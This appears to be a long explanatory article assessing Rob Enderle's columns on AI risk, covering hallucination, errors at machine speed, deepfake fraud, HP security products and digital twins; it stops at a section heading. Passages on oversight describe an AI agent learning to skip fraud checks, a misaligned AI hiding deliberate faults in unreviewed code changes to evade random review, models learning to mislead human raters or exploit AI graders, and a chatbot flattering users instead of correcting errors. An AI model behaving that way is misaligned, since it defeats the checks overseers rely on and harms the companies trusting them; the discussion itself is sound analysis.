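# Rob Enderle's writing on the risks of AI: hallucination, misuse and loss of control

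## Who Rob Enderle is and what he means by AI risk

Rob Enderle is an American analyst who studies technology companies and their products, advises some of those companies, and comments on them in the press. He runs a consultancy, the Enderle Group, from Bend, Oregon, and writes opinion columns for TechNewsWorld and other trade publications. Most of the columns are about laptops, chips, cars and corporate strategy, but a few treat artificial intelligence (AI) as a danger.

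Those few cover chatbots that give wrong answers, fraud with faked voices, workers who lose their jobs to software, and machines that turn on people. Enderle is a business writer rather than an AI researcher, and he argues mostly from what he has seen inside companies, so his career explains a good deal about his warnings.

### Auditor, competitive analyst, consultant

Enderle has a business degree and an MBA from California State University, Long Beach, and qualified as a management accountant in 1989, according to his author page on Torque News, a car-news site. His roles in the 1970s included Jaguar mechanic and reserve sheriff's deputy. He spent the 1980s at IBM and ROLM, a telephone-system maker that IBM had bought, working in finance, marketing, internal audit and competitive analysis. Internal auditors check whether a company's own rules and controls work, and competitive analysts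 study its rivals and advise executives on how to respond.

In the 1990s he moved to firms that sell research on the technology market: first Dataquest, then Giga Information Group from 1996, then Forrester, which took Giga over. He founded the Enderle Group in 2003. (In a 2024 column for TechNewsWorld he writes that he left Forrester and went independent in 2002, so the dates wobble by a year.)

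Rob Enderle's background in auditing shows in his trust in ordinary controls. In TechNewsWorld's *Are Deepfakes Overblown?*, he introduces himself as a former IBM internal auditor and treats a $25 million fraud primarily as a failure of payment rules.

Competitive analysis seems to have influenced him more. In TechNewsWorld's *Our Entire Approach to AI Is Flawed*, he recalls that executives at IBM and Siemens ignored his team's recommendations and fought them. Several of the groups he worked for failed, and his own unit did not survive either. Executives listened to him more after he became an outside analyst, he thinks because he no longer threatened anyone's career.

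There was at least one exception. Microsoft enlisted Enderle and a few other analysts to help Steve Ballmer, then its chief executive, make better decisions, but sidelined them almost immediately. Enderle repeatedly emailed Ballmer to warn him that he would lose his job, and Ballmer did. Enderle still considers this his own failure.

These are Enderle's own recollections, and people who sell advice tend to remember the times it was ignored. But they explain why, when he writes about AI, he keeps returning to executives and to what he calls *decision support*, meaning information and advice that help people choose the right goal before they act.

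### Columns for people who buy technology

A typical Enderle column starts at a vendor event, a conference where a company shows its products to analysts and customers. IT Business Edge's *Rob Enderle* (2026), another author page, lists columns from 2021 and 2022 prompted by events or announcements from Microsoft, BlackBerry, Cisco and Dell. He moves from the event to an anecdote from his career, draws a lesson, and often brings in a film or two. He usually uses little outside evidence. *Our Entire Approach to AI Is Flawed* cites one newspaper comparison of AI products and a psychological theory about why people argue, and otherwise relies on his experience.

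On TechNewsWorld he then recommends a product, which can be an odd match for the column's subject. *4 AI-Driven Outcomes Could Define the Future of Humanity* considers whether machines will one day eliminate mankind, and closes with a review of a $189 headset camera he bought on Kickstarter. The column on AI and bad decisions ends by praising a Taiwanese airline.

Datamation's *Rob Enderle* describes the site's audience as data professionals and technology buyers. TDWI trains data specialists, and most of the eight articles on its contributor page, *Rob Enderle*, help readers choose an AI vendor or avoid a failed project. For this audience, "AI risk" includes the risk of wasting money. When Enderle writes that AI fails, he often means that a company bought a system and got little for it, which is a real problem but a different one from a system that hurts people.

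Enderle does not oppose AI. In a late 2025 TechNewsWorld column, he describes how a business dispute that began with a lawyer's letter made AI "an indispensable professional tool" for him. At the end of 2023, he admitted to TechNewsWorld readers that, like many others, he had "totally missed AI going vertical this year". His later forecasts, some of which run to the end of the century, are best read with that in mind.

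### Who pays him

The biography beneath BigDATAwire's *The Coming Catastrophic Failure Of AI In Business* (2025) lists companies that Enderle has worked for or with over more than 20 years, including Microsoft, HP, IBM, Dell, AMD, Intel, Sony, Toshiba and Siemens. Torque News also lists Lenovo. The biography gives no dates or sums, and some of the companies, such as Gateway and ROLM, stopped being independent long ago, so it doesn't show who pays him today. Still, a large share of the firms whose AI products he discusses are or were his customers.

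The outlets that publish Enderle also have financial interests. He has written for the business sites of the publisher TechnologyAdvice since 2003, according to eSecurity Planet, one of those sites. Datamation, another of the sites, discloses that some of the companies whose products appear there pay TechnologyAdvice.

Enderle openly criticizes Microsoft, even though it is a client. Enderle (2024), in *Why the Current Approach for AI Is Excessively Dangerous*, cites a *Wall Street Journal* comparison that ranked Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, last among its rivals. He thinks this is especially bad because programmers use Copilot to write code. In columns for TechNewsWorld between October 2024 and April 2025, he wrote that he was "extremely disappointed in Microsoft's AI rollout" and wondered whether anybody was using the AI features of its new Copilot+ computers. He also criticizes Intel,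 writing that both it and Microsoft lost chief executives because of bad decisions.

If Enderle's client list influences his writing, it more likely affects the remedies he proposes. He praises HP and AMD in the same run of columns, and the fraud case that opens the deepfake column came from an HP security briefing. He also tends to choose dangers that a better product or a better-managed purchase would fix, and he seldom tells readers to do without AI. This is a guess about incentives, and his 2026 column on humanity's future is evidence against it. There he calls for as much investment in safety as in raw computing power, and for international rules so that no single company or country holds the most powerful systems, both of which would be expensive for the firms he advises.

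### How little of his output is about risk

Datamation's list of Enderle's articles runs to 39 pages, with about a dozen titles on each, and he has published in TechNewsWorld roughly once a week. BigDATAwire's *Rob Enderle* collects another 14 columns. The table counts those whose main subject is AI as a danger to people and leaves out those about failed purchases.

| Outlet | Period | Columns | Mainly about AI as a danger |
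|---|---|---|---|
| Datamation | July to September 2020 | 12 | 0 |
| BigDATAwire | about 2022 to early 2025 | 14 | 4 |
| TechNewsWorld | late 2023 to April 2024 | 20 | 1 |
| TechNewsWorld | May to October 2024 | 20 | 2 |
| TechNewsWorld | October 2024 to April 2025 | 20 | 0 |
| TechNewsWorld | September 2025 to early 2026 | 20 | 1 |
| Torque News | mostly 2026 | 25 | 0 |

That is eight columns out of 131, and four out of 80 on TechNewsWorld, his main platform. A broader count would add a column on robotaxis replacing drivers and one comparing Stargate, a huge project to build data centres for AI, to Skynet, the computer network that attacks mankind in the *Terminator* films. The share would still be under a tenth. His recent work for Torque News is mostly about electric cars, with a few pieces on air taxis and car software.

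These are the main risk columns. TechNewsWorld's dates are approximate and rest on the events that the columns mention.

- Late 2022 or earlier: *Do We Need to Redefine Ethics for AI?* and *The Need to Refocus AI Priorities*, both in BigDATAwire, on AI that helps workers and AI that replaces them.
- Early 2023: TechNewsWorld's *Generative AI Is Immature*, on people who bait chatbots into bad behaviour, their liability for the results, and the chance that a future AI will retaliate.
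- Early 2024: *Are Deepfakes Overblown?* in TechNewsWorld, on fraud with deepfakes, meaning AI-made audio, images or video that imitate a real person.
- Mid-2024: *Our Entire Approach to AI Is Flawed* in TechNewsWorld, on unreliable answers and on executives who would ignore reliable ones.
- 13 June 2024: *Why the Current Approach for AI Is Excessively Dangerous*, which Enderle wrote for BigDATAwire, on companies that make mistakes at machine speed.
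- 17 January 2025: *The Coming Catastrophic Failure Of AI In Business* in BigDATAwire, on the replacement of workers.
- Early 2026: *4 AI-Driven Outcomes Could Define the Future of Humanity* in TechNewsWorld, on four futures that run from a war with machines to a happy partnership.

The list starts in the summer of 2020 and has nothing from the second half of 2026. His Datamation titles from that first summer are mostly cheerful about AI. One credits Microsoft with a product "that could predict the future", and another proposes AI as a fix for Twitter and Facebook. The only sceptical one is *Why AI Is Overhyped?*, from 7 August. He was writing about threats to jobs by late 2022, and about threats to the human species later. The 2026 column also reached people who do not read trade outlets, through a radio interview that 710 KEEL, a station in Shreveport, Louisiana, wrote up for its listeners.

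### Error, misuse and misbehaviour

Enderle uses "dangerous" and "catastrophic" for very different kinds of trouble, and it helps to have separate words for them.

A *hallucination* is a false or invented statement that an AI model presents as fact. Elon Musk never ran a landscaping company, but when a commentator in Fortune (2025) asked several AI systems what he had learned from running one as a teenager, they produced long, confident answers. AI systems can also make other kinds of errors, such as leaving out something important or writing faulty code. Enderle's word in the 2024 columns is "quality", which covers all of these.

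*Misuse* is harm that a person causes by using an AI system for a bad purpose, with the system doing what that person wants. For example, a criminal clones a daughter's voice, rings her parents and demands a ransom.

*Alignment* is the work of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and a system that does otherwise is *misaligned*. A shop might train a chatbot to settle customer complaints and score it on how many it closes in a day. The chatbot may learn to close complaints without settling them. Training has then given it a different goal from the one the shop intended, even though it makes no factual mistake and nobody has misused it.

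*Loss of control* is a situation in which people can no longer correct, stop or direct AI systems. If the shop can switch its chatbot off, it only has a faulty product. An AI agent is a system that uses software tools to carry out multi-step tasks by itself. A family that let one run its heating, door locks and bank account would lose control if the agent started doing the wrong things and nobody in the house could override it. Researchers who worry about loss of control are concerned that the same thing could happen to companies, armies and governments.

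The same loss can happen in any of these ways. Suppose a company pays $50,000 to a crook. Its AI assistant may have misread an invoice, an error that a clerk who checked the figures would have caught. Or the crook may have phoned the accounts department in the finance director's voice. That is misuse, and requiring two people to approve each payment would probably have stopped it. In a third case, the company's AI agent was rewarded in training for clearing invoices quickly and learned to skip the fraud check, so the harm comes from the system's own behaviour. A second approval might still save the money, but the agent will keep skipping checks wherever it can until someone retrains or removes it.

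Enderle does not consistently separate these categories. In TechNewsWorld in 2023, he treats misuse and misalignment as one problem because he thinks that people who mistreat a chatbot teach it to do harm. One of his most frequent complaints fits none of the categories. The January 2025 column in BigDATAwire discusses OpenAI's definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI), "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and concludes that such systems would leave people without jobs. An AGI that did so would be accurate, lawfully used and under control, so his objection is to what it is designed to do.

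Enderle similarly blames the deaths he attributes to Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, on the decision to sell the software before it could do what its name implied. In most of these columns, the underlying problem is a management decision, and AI makes the consequences larger or faster. The clearest exception is the 2026 TechNewsWorld column, in which he refers to the "alignment problem" by name and rates the likelihood of an AI that treats humanity as an obstacle as "low but rising".

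## Unreliable output and mistakes at machine speed

Enderle's fullest argument about AI is that companies use it to go faster before checking that they are going in the right direction. He made it twice in mid-2024, in *Our Entire Approach to AI Is Flawed* for TechNewsWorld and *Why the Current Approach for AI Is Excessively Dangerous* for BigDATAwire.

The idea comes from a class he took while at IBM, run by a professional society for competitive analysts. The instructor argued that most companies pick a goal and immediately try to reach it as quickly as possible. If the goal is wrong, speed only takes them further from where they should be. Enderle's case about AI rests on four claims:

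1. Vendors sell AI on productivity because buyers can easily put a price on it, so quality gets too little attention.
2. AI output is often wrong or incomplete.
3. Speed makes a bad choice worse, and mistakes "at machine speeds" may come too fast for anyone to find and fix.
4. Executives fight good advice when it threatens their status, so even an accurate AI would not automatically improve their decisions.

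He concludes that AI should support decisions first and help employees second. Replacing people and speeding up the work should come last.

### Productivity is a good sales pitch and a bad measurement

Enderle has heard promises of higher productivity before. The industry promised that Windows 95 would pay for itself within a year, but he recalls that it broke so often in its first year that productivity fell.

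Enderle is right about the marketing. Microsoft promotes its Copilot assistant as a way to get more done, but its terms of use describe Copilot as "for entertainment purposes only" and warn users not to rely on it for important advice, according to Digital Watch's *Microsoft markets Copilot as a productivity boost*.

But productivity is harder to measure than he thinks. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, ran a randomised trial in early 2025 with 16 experienced programmers and 246 tasks. The programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI tools, yet afterwards they believed the tools had made them about 20% faster. Those tools are long out of date, so the trial is poor evidence of how AI affects programmers now, but it still gives companies reason to doubt their staff's own estimates of the benefit. This strengthens Enderle's complaint, because buyers may be giving up quality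 for a gain in speed that they have not checked.

### The chatbot contest behind his accuracy claim

Enderle bases his claim that AI output is often wrong on a single *Wall Street Journal* article. Its reporters blind-tested the $20-a-month versions of five chatbots (ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity) on real-life questions and everyday tasks. Perplexity came first overall, according to OODA Loop, a technology site that carries an extract of the article. Enderle reports that Copilot came last and that Gemini also did badly.

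The reporters wrote that this was "not a scientific assessment". They also ranked the five chatbots by usefulness, so one had to come last even if all of them were accurate. Copilot's rank therefore doesn't measure how often it is wrong. Enderle nevertheless cites the article to support the claim that AI results are "incredibly inaccurate or incomplete". He cited it again that July, in TDWI's *The Question Everyone Should Ask Before Deploying AI*, as proof that people cannot trust generative AI.

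Better evidence came later, and much of it supports him. Columbia Journalism Review's *We Compared Eight AI Search Engines. They're All Bad at Citing News* describes a 2025 test in which the search engines gave wrong answers to more than 60% of queries about articles from 20 publishers. Some invented links, and the paid versions gave more confident wrong answers than the free ones. OODA Loop's *5 AI bots took our tough reading test* excerpts a newspaper columnist's account of a test in which experts judged chatbots' answers to 115 questions about a novel, medical research, legal agreements and political speeches. Some answers were superb, but four of the five chatbots made something up.

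The problem persisted in May 2026. Researchers at Forum AI asked four leading chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news, and nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained a factual error, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026).

The rate is tiny on some other subjects. *New sources of inaccuracy?* (Shao, 2025) cites a study in which ChatGPT invented only 0.6% of its academic references on scientific topics where experts broadly agree. A company has to test an AI system on the company's own work to know how far to trust it, because an average over other people's questions won't help much.

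Enderle also wrote in early 2025, in TechNewsWorld's *DeepSeek and the High-Stakes Global AI Race*, that AIs "have become increasingly unreliable over time". He gives no figures, and AIs have probably become more reliable since then. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever*, from May 2026, describes tools that may hallucinate less, but their remaining errors are harder to notice because the text around them is polished and mostly correct. Omissions are especially easy to miss. In a Yale study that Axios describes, AI-written medical notes often left out important details, such as how long a patient's symptoms had lasted.

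His complaints about Microsoft are based more on experience than on tests. In a 2025 column for TechNewsWorld, he describes accepting Microsoft Word's offer to have AI help write that month's column, just after declaring his disappointment with the company's AI. One writer's trial is weak evidence, but Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, also told colleagues that Copilot's links with Gmail and Outlook mostly "don't really work", according to PPC Land's *Microsoft CEO admits Copilot integrations don't really work as adoption falters*. Nadella was describing poor integration, which is a different problem from hallucination.

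### Why models make things up

Enderle blames hallucination on companies that put speed before quality. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum, Vempala and Zhang, 2025) gives a more specific, two-part explanation.

The first part concerns the early stage of training, when a model learns to produce text that resembles a huge body of existing text. A model can learn facts that follow patterns, such as spelling, well. But nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from other people's birthdays, so if the training text mentions it only once, the model has little to go on. Kalai and colleagues show mathematically that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong after this stage.

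The second part explains why later training doesn't remove the habit. Most tests that developers use to compare models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns a tenth of a point more on average than "I don't know", so developers who want high scores end up with models that guess.

Kalai and colleagues propose changing how tests are scored. Each test would state a confidence threshold *t* and deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses three points. A model with 60% confidence in its answer would lose 0.6 points on average by guessing (0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3), so it would score better by answering "I don't know".

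OpenAI, where three of the four researchers worked, published figures alongside the paper that show how counting only right answers can mislead. On a set of hard factual questions, its older o4-mini model got 24% right and 75% wrong, and almost never declined to answer. A newer model, GPT-5-thinking-mini, got 22% right and only 26% wrong, and declined the rest. The older model scores slightly higher on right answers, even though it made nearly three times as many errors.

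Researchers disagree about how much hallucination can be prevented. Shao calls hallucinations "structurally inevitable" for systems that predict the next word. Kalai and colleagues think a model can avoid them by declining to answer when it is unsure, although users may not like an assistant that often declines. On either view, Enderle is partly right about the cause, because developers did pursue something easy to measure, though it was test scores rather than productivity.

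### Do executives reject good advice?

Enderle fears that better answers would make little difference, because executives would rather look right than be right. He first attributed this to confirmation bias, the tendency to accept information that fits one's existing beliefs. He later came across Argumentative Theory, which by his account holds that people evolved to fight to appear right because those who seemed right got the best mates and the highest positions in the tribe.

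Enderle's account of the theory isn't quite right. Mercier and Sperber (2011), the cognitive scientists who set it out in *Why Do Humans Reason?*, argue that reasoning evolved so that people could persuade others and judge others' attempts to persuade them. The theory is meant partly to explain confirmation bias, since people who want to win an argument look for points on their own side, but Enderle treats it as a replacement for confirmation bias. He also leaves out Mercier and Sperber's more hopeful claims, that people judge others' arguments fairly well, at least when they care more about the truth than about winning, and that groups which argue a question through often do better than individuals.

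If they are right, executives can take advice. An AI system should do better if it gives its reasons to a group of managers, who then try to refute them, than if it gives a verdict to a chief executive alone.

Enderle's own career also counts against his gloomy conclusion. Executives ignored him when he was a colleague but listened to him when he was an outsider, which looks like ordinary office politics. Software seems closer to an outsider, since it doesn't compete with colleagues for job titles. He replies that executives who rely on AI may worry that people will find them redundant. That is plausible, but he gives no example of an executive rejecting good advice from an AI system.

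There is better evidence that people trust AI too much. Hackaday's *Why AI Usage May Degrade Human Cognition And Blunt Critical Thinking Skills* describes a 2025 survey in which Lee and colleagues found that people with less self-confidence relied more on the AI being right. Axios describes a Harvard study in which consultants challenged an AI model's mistakes, and the model responded with flattery and other persuasion instead of a correction. Enderle also complains, in the July 2024 TDWI column, that too many buyers think they can trust generative AI. He doesn't try to reconcile his two complaints, though perhaps confident executives ignore AI while their less confident staff believe it.

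### Whose mistake was it?

Enderle moves freely between errors that an AI model makes and bad decisions that managers make. When Copilot writes faulty code, the error is the model's, and a better model or a careful reviewer could fix it. His other examples concern management, including OpenAI's dismissal of its chief executive, Sam Altman, and what he calls the theft of Scarlett Johansson's voice, which OpenAI denies. In TDWI's *Three Areas Where AI Can Make a Huge Difference*, he recalls a case that didn't involve AI, in which the leaders of his software division at IBM dropped quality control because the developers supposedly knew about all the problems already. Quality collapsed, and those executives were gone about a year later.

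His most serious example is Tesla's Autopilot, which he says led to "an impressive number of avoidable deaths". The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration closed a long investigation of Autopilot in April 2024, two months before his column. The agency identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by drivers apparently played a part. It also found a critical gap between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do, and criticised the name for encouraging drivers to expect too much.

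So the regulator supports Enderle's complaint about the name, although he gives no number of deaths and no source. The investigators did not estimate how many of the victims would have died in cars without Autopilot, so their count is not the net number of deaths it caused. This was also not a case of AI working too fast. A more accurate system would have helped, but so would a different name and stricter checks that drivers were paying attention, both of which Tesla's managers could have ordered at any time.

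### His order of priorities

Enderle puts decision support at the top of his list and products like Devin, an AI agent that writes software, near the bottom. (His fear that AI will replace workers belongs with his writing on loss of control.)

Choosing the goal before the pace is sensible, but decision support is an odd place to start with a tool that Enderle considers unreliable. A programmer can run code to see whether it works, but an executive who asks whether to buy a rival company may wait five years to learn whether the advice was good, and even then won't know what would have happened otherwise. Enderle partly recognizes this problem. In the July 2024 TDWI column, he says buyers must make sure AI is dependable before they let it make decisions, which puts reliability ahead of everything on his list.

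His *Three Areas* column for TDWI gives a different list, with quality control at the top. It also proposes that AI should monitor how employees deal with one another and their managers, look for people who work against the company's interests, and calculate what each person contributes as a basis for pay. The same month, he called AI a "largely unreliable tool", so it is hard to see why a company should let it set salaries.

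A better rule might start from how easily a company can undo a mistake. Enderle tells of an Intel employee who put Windows 95 on a machine that ran a chip factory and brought down the whole production line, which could take weeks to restart. A bad first draft of a memo wastes a few minutes. For that kind of work, speed can even help people find the right direction, because they can try several and throw most away.

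### When checking falls behind

The best part of Enderle's argument is his worry that AI will produce errors faster than people can find them. This can happen even when AI makes fewer errors per task than the person it replaces, because it can complete many more tasks.

In a hypothetical company, a programmer makes 20 software changes a day, and 5% of them are faulty. A colleague reviews all 20 and catches every fault. The company then brings in an AI system that makes 400 changes a day, of which only 1% are faulty. The colleague has time to review 50, picked at random.

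| | Programmer | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Changes a day | 20 | 400 |
| Share faulty | 5% | 1% |
| Faulty changes a day | 1 | 4 |
| Changes reviewed | 20 | 50 |
| Faults caught, on average | 1 | 0.5 |
| Faults that get through, on average | 0 | 3.5 |

The AI system is five times as reliable per change, and the reviewer does more than twice as much work as before. Even so, 3.5 faults a day now reach customers. The AI system's error rate would have to fall below 0.3% to bring that down to one a day with the same reviewer.

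Enderle (2025) warned in *Correcting an AI Overreaction On DeepSeek, and Emphasizing the Importance of Quality*, published in March, that quality control cannot cope if a company's "error rate is increasing faster than your productivity". The example shows that quality control can fail well before that point, because output rose twentyfold and faults only fourfold, but faults still outgrew the company's capacity to check.

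The company could also slow down. If it needs only 20 changes a day, the AI system will make one faulty change every five days, and the reviewer will catch it.

Real reviewers do worse than the imaginary one. Axios points out that checking can use up the hours AI saves, and researchers who studied service workers in 2026 found that the workers skipped checking mainly because nobody was paying attention to the errors. Reviewers also need skill, and Enderle wrote in a 2025 TechNewsWorld column that "we are bleeding related skills" as we rely more on AI. If he is right, fewer people will be able to spot a fault.

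Enderle proposes using a second AI to check the first, because "people aren't fast enough". In two columns in 2025, he claimed that DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose cheap R1 model shook technology shares that January, had built in a second AI for quality control, and that other developers had neglected to do so.

He seems to have misunderstood the product. DeepSeek's paper on R1 describes a single model that reasons at length before it answers and often goes back over its own steps, not a second AI that inspects each answer before the user gets it. R1 also wasn't especially accurate. Vectara, a company that measures hallucination, found in 2025 that R1 put unsupported statements into 14.3% of its summaries of short documents, against 3.9% for V3, an earlier DeepSeek model.

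In the same March column, Enderle writes that 85% of AI models fail. In an earlier column for BigDATAwire, he gave the figure as a historical rate of "AI failure". It probably comes from a 2018 forecast by the research firm Gartner about corporate AI projects. A project can fail because nobody wanted the result, so the figure doesn't measure how often models are wrong.

But the remedy itself was a good idea, and Microsoft now sells a version of it. *Microsoft revamps Copilot with Anthropic* (Nolan, 2026) describes a Copilot feature called Critique, in which OpenAI's GPT drafts a response and Anthropic's Claude reviews it for completeness and sound citations before the user sees it. Errors had slowed Copilot's sales to businesses, so Microsoft had a commercial reason to care about quality after all.

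How much a second AI helps depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the first. Suppose it reviews the 350 changes the human reviewer never reaches. If it catches 80% of the faults, 0.7 a day get through. If it misses most of the same faults as the first system and catches only 20%, 2.8 a day do.

OpenAI tested the idea in the same month as Enderle's BigDATAwire column. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese and colleagues (2024) trained a model to criticise another model's code. It caught more bugs than paid human reviewers, but it also reported bugs that did not exist. People working with it caught about as many bugs as it did alone, with fewer false alarms.

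### Supervising work that people cannot fully check

Alignment researchers call this problem *scalable oversight*, meaning how to supervise AI systems whose work is too plentiful or too difficult for people to check. They share Enderle's worry about volume, but also worry about how poor checking affects the AI system itself.

Developers train models partly on human ratings, a technique called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). If the raters can't tell a correct answer from a convincing one, training rewards both, and a model may learn to be convincing. Wen and colleagues (2024) found this in an experiment, reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. RLHF made their models no better at a reading task or a programming task, but people with limited time to check the answers approved wrong ones more often, by about 24% on the reading task and 18% on the programming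 task.

An AI checker can fail in the same way. DeepSeek's researchers had found that a model may learn to exploit an AI grader, so they used fixed rules instead for much of R1's training in mathematics and code. At about the time they were explaining this choice, Enderle praised DeepSeek for adding an AI check.

Enderle comes closest to these concerns in his first DeepSeek column, where he predicts "an even bigger problem with speed and quality" once AI can develop itself. A faulty system could then pass its faults on to its successors before anyone noticed. He still treats the faults as accidents, which can occur anywhere and which a random check has a fair chance of finding.

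A misaligned system might put the faults in changes that nobody reviews. In the invented example, an AI system that could predict which 50 changes the reviewer would read could place all four faults among the other 350. The number that get through would rise only from 3.5 on average to 4, but the faults would be deliberate rather than random, and one might be a hidden way into the company's payment system. Hiring a few more reviewers would not help much if the AI system could also predict which changes they would read.

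## Fraud, deepfakes, cyberattacks and who should answer for them

Enderle has written little about people who use AI to commit crimes. Of the 100 columns he published in TechNewsWorld between late 2023 and about March 2026, one opens on deepfakes and one on cyberattacks, and only the deepfakes column treats AI as a criminal's tool. He has also written a few security columns for other sites that focus on reports and products from HP, which has been his client.

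In 2023 Enderle argued that whoever makes an AI misbehave will have to answer for it, and around April 2026 he asked who is responsible for an AI copy of a person.

### The $25 million video call

In TechNewsWorld's *Are Deepfakes Overblown?*, Enderle describes how an employee of a financial institution in Hong Kong took calls from deepfakes of two executives he knew and wired $25 million to the fraudsters. Nobody discovered the fraud for two weeks. Prospect's *Deepfakes are taking over reality* gives the police account, in which the employee joined a video call with fakes of his chief financial officer and other colleagues.

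Enderle concludes that insiders helped the fraudsters. He reasons that a financial institution would normally never let one person send so much money, so the fraudsters must have known that this one did, and known whom to call. He recommends separation of duties, a rule that no single employee can authorise a large payment. He suggests that a payment of millions of dollars might need signatures from the chief financial officer, the chief executive and an independent board member.

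Enderle's remedy is better than his explanation of the fraud. His argument from the strict habits of financial institutions doesn't apply, because the victim was Arup, a British engineering company, as it confirmed in May 2024. Hong Kong police thought the fraudsters had made the fakes from videos they downloaded beforehand, which would not have required an insider's help. The employee made 15 separate transfers, averaging about $1.7 million, so a rule that covers only the very largest payments might have missed them.

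A second approval helps most when the second person checks separately. Suppose a good deepfake call impersonating the finance director fools one employee in five. If two employees must approve a payment and the fraudsters have to fool each independently, they succeed about once in 25 attempts. But if both employees join the same call and each sees the other believe it, the fraudsters' chance may stay close to one in five. Calling the finance director back on his usual number would probably help more than requiring a third signature.

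Enderle also covers fake kidnappings, in which a criminal imitates a relative in danger. He tells families to call the police, ring the relative's own phone and agree on a secret word in advance, none of which requires a special product.

Enderle is less convincing when he writes that people who pay attention have "no reason to be fooled". *Warning: Humans Cannot Reliably Detect Speech Deepfakes* (Mai et al., 2023) tested 529 people, who caught only 73% of the fakes even though they were listening for them. He also thought that good fakes still took unusual skill, but a year earlier Microsoft's researchers had shown a system that could imitate a voice from a three-second recording. A secret word works even when the listener can't tell that the voice is fake.

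### HP's reports and HP's products

Enderle's security columns take their evidence from HP and present HP's security as the main defence. *The PC’s Sharpened Edge* (TechNewsWorld, September 2025) describes a fake Adobe Reader file with a realistic loading bar, malware hidden in the pixels of images, and the return of Lumma Stealer, a program that steals data. Enderle doesn't attribute any of these attacks to AI. He uses AI as a reason to buy, arguing that PCs that run AI models on private data will attract more attackers and that HP has the best protection.

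Techspective's *Analyzing How Attackers Weaponize Trusted Software* (June 2026) describes malware that AI probably wrote. Criminals offer fake tools for recovering cryptocurrency wallets, which contain data-stealing scripts. The many emojis and odd comments in the code suggest that an AI coding assistant produced it. Enderle concludes that criminals with very little skill can now launch "enterprise-grade" attacks, and that AI agents do much of the work.

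HP's own researcher, Alex Holland, is more restrained. Commenting on the company's previous quarterly report in Digital IT News' *HP Threat Insights Report Shows AI Attacks Evade Defenses*, he says attackers are using AI to save time and effort, "not using AI to raise the bar". He adds that their campaigns are basic but still work. Emojis in a script are also poor evidence of an AI agent, since a person could have asked an ordinary chatbot for the code.

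Cheap, crude attacks can still do a lot of harm. If one email in 10,000 succeeds, a gang that uses AI to send ten times as many emails, no better than before, will find ten times as many victims.

Enderle recommends HP's Sure Click, which opens each risky attachment or web page in a small virtual machine, a sealed-off imitation of a computer inside the real one. Malware infects only the imitation, which disappears when the user closes the file. The approach is sound and works the same way whether a person or an AI wrote the malware.

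Enderle repeats HP's figure of more than 60 billion risky activities isolated with no reported breaches, but most of the attachments and pages counted were presumably harmless. He also reports that at least 11% of the email threats Sure Click identified had got past an email scanner. The data come from HP customers' PCs, as Reutsky (2026) explains about the previous report in *HP Wolf Security Report Finds Attackers More Industrious Than Ever*. Emails that the scanners stopped never reached those PCs, so the 11% figure can't show what share of attacks scanners miss.

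Sure Click would not have saved Arup's money either, because the employee sent it himself. The June column also describes an attack in which fake tax emails persuade office workers to install genuine remote-support software. Enderle's answer to that one is simpler: companies should stop ordinary staff from installing software without approval. Any company can do that on the PCs it already owns.

In 2024 Enderle thought alert staff and proper controls would be enough, but by June 2026 he writes that "human beings will always make mistakes" and wants hardware that withstands them. His recommendation predates the AI boom. Enderle (2021), in *HP Wolf Security Report Shows Threat Landscape Getting Scarier*, already called HP the most advanced hardware vendor for securing PCs and printers. Enderle (2025), in *HP's Unique Advantage in a Hostile World*, called its product "arguably the most secure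 solution" for businesses.

Some of Enderle's eWEEK columns from about 2004 opened by stating that HP was a client. The Techspective column discloses his work for HP only in the biography at the end, and the TechNewsWorld biography names no clients. A column that tells readers to buy from HP should mention the relationship at the top, as he used to do.

### AI copies that act for their owners

Engineers monitor machines such as jet engines using virtual copies called *digital twins*. TechNewsWorld's *Digital Twins and the Risks of AI Immortality* is about copies of people. Enderle imagines an AI agent that has learned a person's voice, habits and way of reasoning, and that negotiates contracts or keeps up friendships while the person sleeps.

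He predicts that by 2030 such a twin will handle 90% of a person's digital life, and that close associates won't be able to tell it from the person by text or voice. He gives no evidence for the date, but it is consistent with an earlier forecast of his, quoted in HackerNoon's *Are digital doppelgangers the future of digital identities*, that the first thinking human twins would arrive "before the end of the decade".

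A twin is in effect a deepfake that its owner has agreed to, and a thief who took one over would have a better tool than the Hong Kong fraudsters had. Enderle discusses hijacking mainly for twins of the dead, and gives the example of someone retraining a lifelong pacifist's twin as a warmonger. A living finance director's twin seems a more likely target. Enderle does recommend "least privilege", which means giving an agent only the access it needs, so a twin might be able to read invoices but not pay them.

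Enderle asks who is responsible if a digital twin defames somebody or makes a disastrous trade, and whether its owner must honour a contract the twin signs. He thinks legal systems are unprepared and suggests a "Digital Power of Attorney".

The law is further along than he suggests. Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, drafted in 1999, which lets software form a contract for a person even if nobody reviewed the deal. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its chatbot misinformed him about fares, and rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. According to *Washington Hits the Kill Switch*, by theaivaults, a court in Munich has since held Google directly liable for false statements in its AI search summaries. Both rulings held the company using the AI responsible, though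 neither concerned private individuals' use of AI.

A power of attorney could limit what a twin may do, but it would not add anyone to pay for the damage. The document normally gives authority to another person, whom the owner can sue for abusing it, but a twin has no money and cannot be sued.

Enderle also wants every digital twin to have a kill switch and a legally binding end date. He notes that a twin due to vanish when its owner's heart stops might have a motive to keep the owner alive. He warns readers not to let a single company such as Google or Meta control the data behind their twins. Yet he then names Meta's camera glasses his product of the week, partly because they might one day supply that data.

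### Whoever makes the AI misbehave

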